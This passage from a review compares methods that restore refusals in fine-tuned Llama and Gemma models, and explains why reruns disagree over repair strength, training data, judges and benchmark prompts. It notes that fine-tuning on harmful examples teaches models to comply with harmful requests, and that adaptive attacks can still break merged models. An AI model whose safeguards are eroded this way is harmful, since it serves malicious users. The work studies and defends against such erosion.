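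They also tested RESTA on eight of the Llama models, where it worked fairly well. The average safety score rose from 50.9 to 56.7, and needless refusals fell slightly. Their own adapter raised safety further, to 59.3, but increased needless refusals. Each repair raised the average over all four measures by 2.3 points. RESTA lowered the general ability score by only 0.5 points, but that score was just 7.3 per cent before the repair, so it had little room to fall.

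### Why the results conflict

More teams have rerun RESTA than any other repair, so it shows the disagreement most clearly. All figures in the next table are percentages or scores out of 100, and higher is better in every column.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | Safety: before | Safety: after | Task or ability: before | Task or ability: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, database queries and harmful examples | 20 | 21 | 76 | 76 |
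| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions and unsafe examples | 39.4 | 94.8 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Seth and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, medical conversations | 57.5 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| Han and Takahashi | Eight Llama-3.2-1B models | 50.9 | 56.7 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

In Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' test, RESTA restored nearly all refusals but erased more than the whole gain from fine-tuning, leaving the model 7 points below the aligned model's task score of 73.6. In Li and colleagues' test, it barely changed refusals or the task score.

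These results are probably different points on similar curves. Li and colleagues used a strength of 1, Han and Takahashi 0.5, and Seth and colleagues 0.3, but these numbers are not comparable because the teams did not all use the same safety vector. A vector of length 4 applied at strength 0.5 moves the weights twice as far as a vector of length 1 applied at strength 1. The length depends on how long and on what data a team trained its unsafe copy, so a strength of 1 can repair a model only weakly in one study and damage it in another. The clinical result is harder to explain this way, because RESTA lowered accuracy there without much benefit to safety, and refusals on AdvBench fell.

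Differences in training also matter. In SafeTune's test, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell by only 2.8 points after training on mathematics, whereas in Djuhera and colleagues' experiment its rate of harmful answers rose by 17 points after training on GSM8K. SafeTune made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while Djuhera and colleagues made six passes at five times that rate. Li and colleagues changed all the weights instead of training a LoRA update, which gives a repair more to correct and may also explain why their models got worse at mathematics. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variation in safety scores even after seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

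Which repair looks best depends on the training data. SafeMERGE's main results come from harmless data, which weakens a model's refusals as a side effect. Li et al. and Marchenko Breneur et al. added harmful examples, which directly teach the model to comply with harmful requests. A correction that is large enough after training on harmless data may be too small after training on harmful examples. The results with harmful examples are therefore relevant to a service whose customers may be malicious, but they are a poor guide for a hospital that trains on its own clean records.

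Safety scores also depend on the prompts and the judge. The Llama-3.1-8B model that Seth and colleagues trained on medical data refused 79.5 per cent of HarmBench prompts but only 22.1 per cent of AdvBench prompts. They used a trained judge for HarmBench, but for AdvBench they checked whether the answer began with a known refusal phrase. A model that declines in a doctor's words could fail the AdvBench test without giving any harmful advice, although the different prompts may also contribute to the gap. Before repair, Li and colleagues' second judge counted far more answers as refusals than their main judge marked as safe. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that merged models which refuse a fixed set of harmful prompts can still give way to attacks that search for a weakness, so a good score on fixed prompts can overstate a model's safety.

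A team's tuning tends to favour the method it developed. Ao and colleagues had reported that their way of choosing layers, Safe Pruning LoRA, was slightly safer than Safe LoRA. But in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' test on Gemma-3-4B, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate to 4.04 per cent, while Safe Pruning LoRA left it at 50.19 per cent, though with the highest task score of all. Safe Pruning LoRA may have needed a stronger setting. None of the reruns did all three things needed to find out: apply every repair to the same fine-tuned model, vary each repair's strength on prompts kept apart from the final test, and compare the repairs' accuracy at equal levels of safety.
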